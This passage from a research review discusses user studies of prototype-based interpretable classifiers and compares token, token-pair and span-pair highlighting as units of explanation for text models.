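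Explanation by example also assumes that people see the resemblance the model calculated. Researchers have tested this mainly with images, and the results are poor.

*HIVE* (2021) asked people to rate the similarity between prototypes and the image parts a model had matched to them. For ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, people's ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). ProtoPNet's scores had no significant relationship with people's ratings either. When people used ProtoTree's explanations to judge whether its predictions were right, they were correct 53.6% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

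Later models still often match prototypes to image regions that people don't find similar. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people judged 1,984 pairs of a prototype and the image region that had activated it. They found only 43% of the pairs similar for TesNet, the best method, and 40% for ProtoPNet.

A picture of a prototype doesn't show which of its features matter. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) gives an example in which two patches look different to people, but the model treats them as alike because of their texture. The paper proposes adding a note on how much colour, shape, texture, contrast and saturation each contribute. A similar note could help with text. If a classifier matched "pricey but worth it" to "overpriced", the note could show the reader that they matched because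 both are about price.

Showing several examples of each prototype also seems to help. The model in *This Looks Like Those* (2023) illustrates each prototype with several pictures. People got 62.1% of their answers right with its explanations and 51.5% with ProtoPNet's, which was not significantly better than random guessing. Several examples probably help because they let people work out what the pictures have in common.

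These findings may not fully apply to text. The meaning of a sentence is clearer than that of a patch of feathers, and participants in the ProtoryNet survey often agreed with the model's matches. But the findings still complicate any comparison between levels. ProtoryNet shows one sentence for each prototype and ProtoLens shows three, so if people understood ProtoLens better, the extra examples could be the reason.

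### Has anyone changed only the level?

None of these experiments changes only the level of the prototypes. Wei and Zhu's test of window sizes comes closest, because it keeps the model and the reviews the same. But ProtoLens sets the length of its spans separately, so every window size produces phrase-level explanations. The comparison of ProSeNet and ProtoryNet on short and long reviews does change the level, but it also changes much of the model.

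Research on highlighting compares units more cleanly, though without prototypes. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compares three ways of marking the parts of an input that affected a prediction: as single tokens, pairs of tokens, or pairs of longer spans. When a model checks a claim against evidence, the token-pair method might link "USA" to "California", while the span-pair method links "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County". The longer link is easier to follow because each half means something by itself.

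Pairs of spans did best on most of the properties Sun measured, even though they were not the finest unit. They also involved a trade-off between comprehensiveness (how much the prediction depends on the highlighted text) and agreement with the passages people had marked. A designer of phrase prototypes could have to make the same choice between the span that affected the prediction and the span a reader would have picked.

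In another study in the thesis, people checking an AI system's verdicts on factual claims generally considered the evidence itself the most reliable source, ahead of the explanations. For the hotel review, this would mean rereading the four sentences, which takes a few seconds. Explanations at several levels would be more useful for a long document, or for hundreds of reviews at once, but the ProtoryNet and ProtoTEx studies tested neither case and didn't let anyone choose between one level and several. The case for showing phrases, sentences and documents together therefore still rests on examples like "pricey but worth it", where it is easy to see what a single level leaves out.
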